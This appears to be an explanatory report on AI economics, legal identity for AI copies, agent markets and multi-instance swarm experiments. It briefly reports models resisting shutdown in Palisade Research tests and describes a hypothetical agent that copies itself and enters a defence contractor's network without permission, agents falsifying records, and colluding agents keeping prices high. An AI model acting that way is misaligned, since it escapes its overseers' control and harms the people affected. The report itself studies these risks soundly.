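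Wages can grow in a version of Restrepo's model where AI also does science and improves technology. Better technology raises the value of each unit of compute, and so the value of the compute a worker saves. If compute grows by 20% a year and ideas become harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in the model), technology and wages grow by 10% a year and output by 30%. This gives some support to Noahpinion's optimism, although labour's share of income still falls towards zero.

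Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions whether machines will be able to do all physical work. If they can't do some essential physical job with any amount of compute, or if the supply of compute stops growing, the economy stays in the "only people" half of the table, where wages rise with compute and labour keeps half of all income. In Bara's example, automating a physical task takes ten million times as much compute as automating a mental one. If compute grows by about 22% a year, closing that gap would take roughly 80 years. AI computing power recently grew 2.6 times in a single year, and at that pace it would take about 17.

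### Genius on Demand

The models so far sort tasks by how much compute they take. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, sort questions by how far they are from anything people already know. They place all questions on a line of length 1, with a single known answer in the middle. A manager sends each question to one of three kinds of worker:

- A routine worker extrapolates from the known answer. The result is worth 1 − d/q, where d is the distance from the known answer, and a routine worker can't usefully answer anything further away than q.
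- A human genius works out the exact answer from scratch, with an effort that grows with the square of the distance. The result is worth 1 − ηd², after subtracting the effort.
- An AI genius works in the same way but may find distant questions harder, so its cost, η_AI, is at least as high as η. Human geniuses are scarce, while AI geniuses are available in unlimited numbers.

The table uses q = 0.25, η = 1 and η_AI = 3.

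| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Before AI arrives, the manager assigns the few human geniuses to questions at a distance of about 0.25. Some questions are harder, but a genius adds the most at this distance because a routine worker is useless there and the effort is still moderate. When AI arrives, routine workers at first keep their questions because organisations change slowly. Human geniuses move to the outer part of the range they already covered, where their lead over AI is largest, and AI takes over the rest of that range along with questions nobody had answered before. Later the manager reassigns everyone, giving human geniuses the most distant questions and AI everything else, including all the routine work.

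Routine workers lose all their questions to AI if η_AI is no more than 1/q², which is 16 here. At exactly 16, an AI's answer at a distance of 0.25 is worth nothing, so the condition means that AI can usefully answer questions at least as far out as routine workers can. If η_AI were 20, routine workers would keep only the hardest questions they can handle, those between 0.20 and 0.25, and AI would take the easier ones.

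The result depends heavily on the assumption that the supply of AI is unlimited. If chips were scarce, the manager would use AI first on questions where routine workers are useless, and leave routine workers the questions close to known answers, where AI improves on them least. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that new answers don't add to what everyone knows. If someone wrote those answers down, routine workers could use each one as a new starting point. The questions are also taken as given, so the model doesn't cover who picks the research problems.

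The human geniuses keep their role only because the model assumes that AI never beats the best people at distant questions. If η_AI were lower than η, the geniuses would be at their greatest disadvantage on the most distant questions, and with unlimited AI, every question would go to AI.

### When problems are scarcer than compute

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, responds to *Genius on Demand* by asking what would be scarce if compute were not. One candidate is problems that are ready for an AI to work on, since somebody has to turn a vague need into a clear task, supply the data and check the result. Suppose an AI creates 0.8 of value on each task. If preparing a task costs 0.5, businesses keep preparing new ones until all the compute is busy, compute rents for the remaining 0.3, and people can earn money by saving compute. If preparation costs 0.9, nobody prepares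 new tasks, some compute is idle, and the rent falls to zero. AI then takes the existing tasks, and everyone less capable than the AI loses their job.

That outcome also requires AI to work without a person. If every task needs a human to take responsibility or do something physical, free compute makes people the scarce resource, and all the income goes to them. Garicano gives the example of radiology. Software began to beat radiologists on some benchmarks in 2017, but radiologists' pay was at a record high in 2025 because hospitals still kept a person on every case. So people would become as redundant as horses only if AI works alone, there is more compute than tasks to use it on, and new tasks are expensive to prepare.

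### Would superintelligent agents trade with people?

In the translation example, both sides gain from trade even though AI is better at everything. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach the opposite conclusion. One of their theorems covers a market in which two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans can all buy from one another. In every equilibrium, the AI agents supply themselves or buy from each other, the humans do the same among themselves, and the humans get no benefit from the AI agents.

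The proof first shows that powerful agents never buy from humans, because a powerful agent would get more satisfaction from spending the same dollar on its own products and would keep the dollar circulating in its own economy. A human who buys from powerful agents therefore never gets the money back and eventually runs out, so humans don't buy from them either.

A simpler result in the paper shows how much the outcome depends on money. Two traders share $100, and each gets 1 unit of satisfaction per dollar spent on their own products and 1.5 per dollar spent on the other's. If both spend everything on each other's products, each holds $50 on average and gets 75 units per round. But if one stops buying while the other continues, the one who stopped ends up with all the money and gets 100 units per round by spending it on their own products. Because each can gain this way, neither buys from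 the other, and each gets only 50 units. Trade can survive only if both traders get at least twice as much satisfaction per dollar from the other's products as from their own.

The theorem about powerful agents needs several conditions:

- Every buyer, including the powerful agents themselves, gets more per dollar from any powerful seller than from any weak one.
- That amount never changes, so weak sellers can't win customers by cutting their prices and nobody tires of a product.
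- The total amount of money is fixed, and each agent keeps what it earns.
- Each agent sticks to one pattern of spending and cares only about its average satisfaction in the very long run.

The first two conditions rule out the usual gains from trade. In the translation example, an instance that owned itself could spend half an hour translating and give up $100 of engineering work, or it could pay a person $40 for the same translation. Hiring the person is the better deal even though the person is worse at translating. Poor countries sell to rich ones for the same reason. Doing all the work itself would also take an agent time, and collecting all the money wouldn't give it more hours in the day.

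Strong agents might still trade only with each other, for the more ordinary reason that hiring people isn't worth it. Suppose a translator's hour saves half an instance-hour. If explaining the job and checking the result also took half an instance-hour, no wage would be low enough to make the trade worthwhile. Even without that overhead, if an instance-hour costs $2, the translator's hour is worth only $1, and the trade fails if people can't live on less than $15 an hour. People would be no worse off if they could go on trading among themselves as before, but they would need to keep their land and energy to do so.

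### Ownership, demand and possible counter-evidence

Each model makes assumptions about who receives AI's income and what buyers want, and these affect the results at least as much as the AI's abilities do.

| Model | Who receives AI's income | Demand | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce compute (Noahpinion, Zhu) | Whoever owns the chips | Pay stays high only if valuable new uses keep up with new chips | People earn far more for years than the compute that could fully replace them would cost |
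| Restrepo | Owners of compute, who could be a few people or the public | Buyers always want more output as compute grows | Labour's share of income holds steady long after AI can do all essential work |
| *Genius on Demand* | Left open, since the model counts value and not pay | A fixed, even spread of questions | AI is plentiful, but human experts move towards familiar questions |
| Garicano | Whoever owns the scarce thing: compute, tasks or human time | Businesses create tasks whenever it pays | Chips stand idle, AI works alone, and less skilled people keep good jobs |
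| Cai and colleagues | Each agent keeps its own earnings | Fixed satisfaction per dollar | AI agents with their own money regularly buy work from people that they could do themselves |

If people own the AI agents and receive their profits, the theorem of Cai and colleagues no longer applies, because the money people spend on AI returns to them as dividends. In Restrepo's model, ownership doesn't affect wages or output, but it determines who gets nearly all of the income. Restrepo mentions a universal income and public ownership of compute as ways to share it.

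None of these models includes a lasting preference among buyers for human work. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* points to coffee shops that are hiring more baristas per store and rolling back automation because customers value hospitality. Restrepo doubts that such preferences would survive a big enough difference in quality, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. They probably wouldn't, but coffee shop customers may still prefer human service. If people spent a constant share of a growing income on services from other people, labour's share would stop falling, much as it does in Bara's version of the model. Household budgets could show whether people are spending this way well before anyone settles what AI can do.

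## Institutions for copies: contracts, identity and public office

Economists model a job as a set of tasks, but it is also a position with rights and duties. When a hospital hires a translator, somebody has to sign the contract, keep patients' details confidential, collect the pay and answer in court if a mistranslated dose harms someone. An AI instance that translates better than any person may still be unable to do these other things. Most institutional roles rely on people being single, lasting individuals who have reputations, own property and can be punished, though some roles need these features much more than others.

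An employee needs them least, because the employer supplies the name, the money and the instructions, and usually pays for harm the employee does at work. An instance already fits this role fairly well, as long as it leaves good notes for whichever instance continues its work. But it can't bear personal liability. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article about telling AI agents apart, describes an imaginary legal system in which only Walmart could be held responsible for a murder committed by one of its employees. Walmart could rarely foresee such a crime, while the employee could prevent it by not committing it. A firm that employs instances has the same problem when they do something it could not have predicted.

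A manager also makes commitments for the firm. A supplier who receives an order for a thousand tonnes of steel needs to know that it binds the company. If a person sent the order, the supplier can check their name and job title. Authorised and unauthorised AI instances look the same, so the firm would need something like a digital signature that only its authorised instances can use. Delaware, where many large American firms are incorporated, requires company directors to be human, so an AI cannot sit on the board of a company incorporated there.

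Customers who hire a contractor rely on its record and its ability to pay damages. An instance has no money, and its record is hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 instances of one model plan delivery routes for different clients, and one of them includes a road that doesn't exist. That instance has probably stopped running by the time anyone complains. Because the others share its weights, its mistake is some evidence that they are unreliable too, and much stronger evidence than one plumber's mistake would be against other plumbers. It is therefore more useful to track the reputation of the model and its instructions, which the developer and the operator have the most reason to protect. *An Economy of AI Agents* adds that agents might erase or falsify their records, and that it is unclear whether an agent should be permanently blacklisted for one accidental breach of contract.

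An owner must be recognised by courts and continue to exist over time. It need not be human, since a company can own a factory for a century while all its shareholders and employees change. With copies, it is hard to decide which one is the owner. If an instance with $1,000 becomes two, the law needs a rule for dividing the money.

A judge doesn't need to own property, and an instance with no friends, career or bank account might be hard to bribe. But copies hearing an appeal might repeat the original judge's mistakes. If each judge gets 10% of cases wrong, a majority of three judges who err independently gets about 2.8% wrong, while three copies that make the same mistakes still get 10% wrong. Litigants could also rent the same model and test 10,000 versions of an argument on it before the hearing. A court could reduce both problems by using several different models and keeping their instructions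 secret, though people would reasonably object to secret instructions for judges.

An official exercises power on behalf of the public, which needs a way to take that power back. An operator can stop an AI official in a second, but a replacement with the same weights and instructions would carry on as before. Prosecuting an instance also makes little sense, so a human has to remain answerable.

Albania kept a human legally responsible when it gave an AI system, Diella, the title of minister in September 2025. Diella had started that year as an assistant that helped citizens obtain documents from the government's online portal. Prime Minister Edi Rama said it would keep public tenders free of corruption, and he planned to give it decisions on tenders step by step. But the presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister.

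### Gurney's chart of institutions

Instances fit these roles badly partly because people designed the roles for themselves. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, points out that researchers drew their list of economic institutions, such as auctions and service contracts, only from human societies. In a service contract, the same party normally has the skill, owes the work, does it, bears the liability and collects the payment. This arrangement suits workers who each remain one person, take years to learn a skill, and do work that is hard to check. With AI agents, an owner can copy the skill without copying the bank account or the contract, and can start an instance that exists for a single task.

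Gurney therefore treats institutions as a space of possible designs and proposes a provisional chart with nine features. The table applies these features to an ordinary translation contract.

| Feature | Question | Translation contract |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Which positions exist, and who fills them when? | One client and one translator |
| Rights | Who has which claims, duties, powers and liabilities? | The translator owes the text, the client owes the fee |
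| Allocation | What determines who gets what, and who can make it binding? | The client chooses a translator |
| Information | What reaches whom, and with what force? | A signed offer is binding, a casual estimate is not |
| Time | Which deadlines, durations and sequences matter? | Delivery by Friday |
| State | Which facts persist? | An unpaid fee stays due |
| Process | Who can start, block, contest or complete a step? | The client can reject a bad translation |
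| Value | In what units do the parties compare and settle? | Dollars |
| External recognition | How does it connect to other institutions? | A court can enforce the contract |

Institutions with different names may differ only slightly. Sealed-bid and open-outcry auctions can have the same rule for who wins and differ only in what bidders know about each other's bids. Barter becomes a sale when both sides use a common unit of value and settle in it. The chart also contains combinations that have no familiar name, and Gurney wants researchers to search these for arrangements that suit AI agents.

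A small simulation shows what such a search might find. Sixteen route-planning providers each make one exact copy of their planning skill. Eight customers post 64 tasks and pay in advance, and the tasks compete for four computing slots. Gurney ran the simulation under three sets of rules about what a copy is.

| | New supplier | Licence | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the copy | An independent competitor | Extra capacity, with no standing of its own | A successor of the original |
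| Who owns the copied skill | The copy | The original provider | The copy |
| Who owes the work | The supplier that takes the task | A temporary instance with no account | The whole lineage jointly |
| Who collects the payment | That supplier | The original provider | Whichever member does the work |
| Participants at the end | 40 | 24, plus 64 temporary instances | 40 |

The providers complete every task under all three sets of rules, along the same routes and at the same times. A technician watching the computers could not tell which rules were in force.

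Only copyable agents could use the lineage arrangement. When a provider splits, its successor receives its skill and its standing commitment to serve customers, but none of its money. All members share a single duty for each task, and once any member has done the work, the others no longer owe it. Partners in a human partnership can share duties, but they can't create a new partner who already has an old partner's skill and promises. Gurney found partial equivalents in corporate law and group commitments, but no existing institution matching the whole arrangement.

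The simulation shows only that a computer can apply these rules consistently. No task failed, so no lineage had to compensate a customer, which is where the arrangement looks weakest. Suppose a provider with $1,000 splits into ten copies that all share its duties, but only one keeps the money. If that copy spends it before something goes wrong, all ten owe the customer compensation and none can pay. A workable version would probably have to make the lineage set money aside. Gurney also accepts that a careful search might keep leading back to familiar institutions, which would suggest that they suit more than just humans.

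### Which copy should the law punish?

Under Gurney's lineage approach, the parties to a contract can multiply. Arbel and colleagues would instead place the copies within a fixed legal structure. Their article opens with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection, and the agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because something in this group used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the instances no longer exist, and nobody can say which one made the decision.

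Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs to identify AIs in two ways. "Thin" identity links each action to a human who may be responsible for it. "Thick" identity sorts AI processes into agents with stable goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. They explain thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's acts won't deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, a court has to punish both, because Anna will willingly confess to anything Betty does.

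Some AI models may treat other copies as partial substitutes for themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by the research group Palisade Research, in which models that resisted shutdown did so more often after reading that no other copy of them existed. The change in wording could also have affected the models' behaviour for other reasons.

Their proposed container is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would work as follows:

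1. Identifiable humans own the company, which can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name.
2. The owners give an AI manager a digital certificate, and the law ignores any act that doesn't carry it.
3. The manager can pass limited permissions to other instances, such as permission to spend $500 on data.
4. If the company does harm, a court can take its money. The owners may also have to pay if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

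An A-corp's AI managers would need money and computing for almost any goal, so they would have a reason to keep the company out of trouble and to share control only with instances that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of resources. A court could fine the company without working out how many agents were inside it.

Like the threat of dismissal, a fine may have little effect on an instance whose task ends tonight. An A-corp, like a human company, might also own too little to pay for the harm it causes, so lawmakers could require insurance or a minimum amount of capital. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would make AI agents easier to trace, but this holds only if other businesses refuse to deal with agents that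 don't belong to an A-corp.

### The case for markets among agents

AI agents can trade on behalf of people without having legal rights of their own. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 survey of AI agents in digital markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that transaction costs consist largely of human labour, which AI agents could replace at very little cost. An agent also has no reason to hurry, so it could start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026, and it could bargain with many landlords at once.

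Some of the largest gains may come from market designs that people have found too laborious to use. In the deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, every job seeker applies to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until no rejected applicant has anyone left to apply to. No worker and employer would then both prefer each other to the match they have. The method requires people to rank all their options, which few would do for 5,000 employers, but an agent could produce the ranking from a description of what the person wants.

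The ranking is only as good as the agent's understanding of the person. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. When enough traits matter, small errors in the clones add up, and people do better by meeting two candidates themselves than by letting clones search an unlimited number. Shahidi and colleagues likewise expect people to delegate simple choices first. For example, a house seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things.

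*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes sharing scarce resources among agents by giving every user the same budget in a special currency. If two people's assistants want the same hotel room, they bid for it, and the one that gives way can receive compensation to spend on something its user values more. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who called a division fair if nobody would rather have somebody else's share. Suppose Ana pays 60 of her 100 credits for a room on the beach, and Ben pays 10 of his 100 for one near the station. Ana then has the beach room and 40 credits, and Ben has the station room and 90. The division is fair if neither would rather have what the other has.

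Agents could also pay each other. If one agent answers a user's question with help from three others, it would share the payment with them according to how useful each contribution was. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to specialise as a result.

They call this system a sandbox economy. Its permeability is how easily events inside it affect the ordinary economy, and vice versa. A separate currency would make it less permeable and might contain a crash. They expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people deliberately design it otherwise.

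### Congestion, concentration and enforcement

Very low transaction costs can also make a market worse. When a tailored job application took an evening to write, it showed that the applicant was serious. If 1,000 people let their agents apply for 500 jobs each instead of 5, employers must screen 500,000 applications instead of 5,000, and they learn less from each one. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees or limits. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for reading their pages.

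Copying creates a further problem wherever a market gives something to each participant. If every user receives 100 credits, someone who passes off 50 instances as 50 users receives 5,000. Equal budgets therefore require a reliable count of people. One system scans irises to check that each account belongs to a different human, but it would need very wide adoption to make much difference.

Fees do little to reduce concentration. A few firms control the computing power, data and distribution that leading agents need. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A borrowed agent works smoothly on that platform but may steer customers towards what the platform wants to sell. Equal budgets wouldn't make bargaining equal either. Tomašev and colleagues cite tests in which more capable assistants got better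 deals for their users, and small advantages would add up if assistants haggled thousands of times a day. One developer might also supply the agents for a whole market, and *An Economy of AI Agents* warns that it could sell agents that jointly keep prices high.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026) illustrates the enforcement problem with a hundred fishing boats whose crews are warned about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a full catch. Fewer boats will turn back next time unless somebody punishes the ten. Bariach argues that AI agents have no harbourmaster, fines or reputations yet, so well-behaved agents may lose out to the others, however carefully developers train them.

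That is too pessimistic about agents that work for a known company, because their customers can sue the company, but it is fair about agents that nobody can trace. Courts are also far too slow for some of the damage agents could do. Automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, which, according to *An Economy of AI Agents*, wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the safeguards in place before the agents start trading.

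*An Economy of AI Agents* also describes a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, which shows how badly a market could fail if buyers can't reliably tell good machines from bad ones. The machines can make either goods for people or more machines. The bad ones are mutants that copy themselves faster than they should. They take over, and eventually machines produce only machines and people get nothing.

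### The legal position in 2026

AI agents can't own property or make contracts in their own name in the United States or the European Union. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. The European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic person" for some robots in 2017, but the EU has since treated AI mainly as a product. Its 2024 directive on product liability covers software and updates, so people can claim compensation for harm from a defective AI system without proving that the maker was negligent. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

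When one person acts for another, the principal is usually liable only for acts within the authority that the agent had or appeared to have. If a user tells an AI agent to "go make $1 million", it is hard to say which acts fall outside that authority. *An Economy of AI Agents* outlines two solutions. Lawmakers could require every AI agent to be registered to a person or company that is responsible for everything the agent does. Or they could give agents legal personhood and assets that a court can seize.

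Registration suits today's short-lived instances better, but few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. The A-corp combines registered human owners with assets that a court can reach. *An Economy of AI Agents* also suggests something like professional licences for agents in law or finance. If such a licence covered a model and its training, a million instances could enter a profession through a single test and all be removed from it after one serious mistake.

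### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said at Harvard that the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people agree about this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good, and he urged his listeners to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In November, Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity, but called this "not my preferred outcome".

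In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios article of 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also listed earlier remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February interview about "life-critical, safety-critical cases", he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to people. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions.

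Executives at rival companies had objected to such a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

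Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes letting AI govern society, but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting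 humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the topic.

In these statements, Amodei, Wang and Altman all reject AI rule, so their public disagreement is narrower than the word "surrender" suggests. Amodei's distinction is clear for a car or a cancer drug but much less clear for government, which consists largely of tasks. Suppose a ministry receives 10,000 benefit claims a day, AI instances draft the decisions, and ten officials sign them, each with less than 30 seconds per claim in an eight-hour day. The instances only complete tasks and a human signs every decision, but in practice the instances decide who gets benefits. The officials would keep their titles but lose most of their power, unlike Albania's prime minister, who kept the responsibility when he gave an AI a title. Whether the officials still govern depends on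 how often they change a draft, and on whether they have enough time and information to know when they should.

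## Experiments on how identical instances divide work

The economic models take as given how well copies work together, and proposals such as the A-corp assume that instances can organise themselves inside a company. Researchers have begun to test this by starting a few dozen instances of one model, giving them all the same instructions and recording who does what. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers a wide range of such tests on several generations of its Claude models. Since most of the instances start alike, any division of labour has to come from what each one reads and the messages they exchange.

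### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic often looks for security flaws in open-source software by having instances work on separate pieces of code without contact. To see whether cooperation would help, it gave 45 instances the same list of 15 software projects and the same instruction to find flaws. Each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and could post on a shared forum. The instances reviewed each other's findings, and a separate instance judged whether each flaw was real and new.

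Running on Claude Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate instances found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm found about twelve times as many flaws, but it also used about four times as many tokens and could search more of the code. Anthropic had told the separate instances to look in each project's core directories, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside those directories.

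| | Swarm | Separate instances | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 | 12.7 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Flaws in core code per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 | about 1.5 |

The last row divides the swarm's core flaws by all its tokens, including those it spent elsewhere. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on core code. That seems fair, because one side found only 21 flaws and chance could explain a gap of this size. Most of the swarm's advantage therefore came from being free to choose where to look. Separate instances with the same freedom might have found many of the same flaws, but the test didn't include such a group.

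*Avalon-M1* (2026) compares its teams of AI agents with a cleaner baseline. Eight instances attempt a task without any contact, and then the same model reads all eight attempts and submits one. If a team of eight instances that can message each other does better, the extra gain comes from coordination and not just from running more instances.

The swarm found only 12, or 57%, of the 21 flaws that the separate instances found. If it found the same share of all the flaws, its 133 or so core flaws were part of a total of perhaps 230. The true total is probably higher, because both searches would tend to find the easy ones. The swarm was still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate late in the run, which is consistent with many being left.

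The instances in the swarm also began to specialise, building their own tools and concentrating on particular types of flaw without being assigned to them. An instance that has built a tool for finding one type of flaw gains a comparative advantage in finding it, because any other instance would first have to build the tool or learn to use it. The forum presumably also helped, by letting instances see which jobs others were already doing.

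Anthropic predicts that this kind of specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search, but the results for core code don't show that yet. The same arrangement found only 41 flaws when it ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so a forum doesn't make up for weaker instances.

### Building a game together

An instance that misses a flaw does not spoil anyone else's search. In most large software projects, though, one person's change can break another's. To test this kind of work, Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 instances to build a text-based fantasy game for people to play in a web browser. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared store of code. The test covered five models and three ways of organising them:

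- The instances should form teams and work together.
- They should fill particular kinds of team, such as core programming, artistic direction or play-testing.
- They should take their assignments from one instance, which Anthropic had appointed chief executive.

These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for people, had baffling screens, and were very hard to learn. Patel's automated firm depends on a chief executive with copies at every level, but appointing a chief executive achieved little here, possibly because it had the same weights as its staff and no extra information. Since every arrangement failed, the experiment is weak evidence about which is best.

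Roles may matter more when they change what an instance reads. *Agent swarm model economics*, by the software company Cursor, describes the company's own swarm, in which planners never write code and workers never plan. Cursor thinks single agents drift off course on long jobs because they have to keep both the overall goal and the details in context. In the swarm, a planner has room for the goal because it never sees the details, and a worker can use its whole context for one narrow task.

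The models in the game test differed a lot in how they shared the work. Anthropic measured how many pull requests (proposed changes to the main version of the code) each swarm merged, and how much of the code in an instance's files came from other instances.

As an example of the second measure, suppose an instance wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other instances wrote the rest. Weighting the others' share of each file by the instance's own share gives a code-sharing score of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%. An instance that wrote only in files no other instance touched would score zero.

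| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large swarms | Low, though instances changed the same files and got in each other's way |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very low, because each instance kept to its own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 instances, the Sonnet 4.6 swarm opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 swarm 980, but they merged few of them and often abandoned those that conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly working together. This can be sensible. Anthropic notes that explaining a task to another agent takes about as much work as doing it, and human software companies also give each team its own part of the code. But someone still has to make the parts fit together for the game to be good.

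Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, was the only one whose instances worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes. Its games were also poor. File overlap and the share of changes merged show whether instances get in each other's way, but they don't measure the quality of the game.

Twelve hours is also a short time for an organisation. At about four times human speed, it gives each instance roughly one working week of thought, which is enough to write a game but not to release it, hear complaints from players and reorganise the teams in response. A chief executive or fixed departments might begin to matter only at that stage.

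### When every copy has the same idea

In an early version of the game test, 30 instances of one model started work at the same moment. Eighteen of them each created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several instances in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

The same thing happened when Anthropic asked each member of a swarm to create something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws pictures by simulating light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own source code. Members with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have shared what they learned on the forum.

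Conformity of this kind makes a large population less useful for exploring. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising ideas and a thousand instances to test them. If every instance ranks the ideas in the same order and starts with the first, the laboratory tests one idea a thousand times. To get the other nine tested, someone has to assign them, or the instances have to notice the duplication and switch to different ideas.

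Conformity can also overload a shared resource. Anthropic had instances manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The instances soon wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Asking more often makes sense for one instance as long as the others don't do the same. People overload queues too, but some give up or come back later, which leaves room for the rest. Copies that all reason alike might all keep asking. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the instances also settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

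Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, and says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and how willing the model is to cooperate. A simpler remedy is to make the copies less alike. Computer networks have long handled a similar problem by having each device wait a random time before retrying. Copies might find it easier than people to adopt such a rule, since an argument that convinces one will probably convince the rest.

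All the participants in these tests were Claude models, so the tests can't show how much of the conformity would disappear in a mixed population. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more in their behavior, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude. But Amodei's country of geniuses consists of copies of one model, so the tests resemble it more closely than today's mix of agents on the internet does. Giving the instances different histories would reduce the conformity, though nobody has yet shown how different the histories need to be.

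### Pooling what each instance knows

Specialists are useful to a group only if they pass on what they have learned. Psychologists use "hidden profile" problems to test whether people do this, and Anthropic gave similar problems to groups of four instances. Each group chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts shared by all four instances favoured the wrong option, while each decisive fact was known to only one instance. For example, all four might know that one candidate has the better degree and more experience, but only one knows that he falsified his last employer's accounts.

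The instances discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 rounds for each model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 picked the right option about 85% of the time, while the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. Tossing a coin would have been right half the time. Most models did worse because their discussions relied on the facts everyone already had, which were misleading. Groups of people make the same mistake when members never mention facts that only they know, or don't press them once the others seem to agree.

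A single instance with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. The models could judge the evidence well, but lost some of it when it was split among four instances. Patel expected almost no miscommunication inside a firm of copies, and the best model came much closer to that than the others. Even so, if all the facts fit into one context, having one instance read them all works better.

An instance can also make the opposite mistake and believe everything its colleagues tell it. In another test, Anthropic had an instance make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted "scouts". One scout lied at a fixed rate, but the reports overlapped, so a careful instance could notice that this scout kept contradicting the others. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

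Making every instance more sceptical would protect them from a liar, but it would also make them more likely to ignore a colleague who is the only one to know something important. An instance has to judge who is likely to be right about what, which is harder when its colleagues have no track record.

Pooling information also gets harder as the group grows. *s$^3$* (2026), a study of training swarms to cooperate, counts the situations an agent may face while waiting for reports. Each of the other N − 1 agents in a group of N has either reported or not, so there are 2^(N−1) possibilities, or 8 for four agents and 32,768 for sixteen. If every agent broadcasts one message to all the others, the group receives N(N − 1) messages in total, or 12 for four agents and 240 for sixteen.

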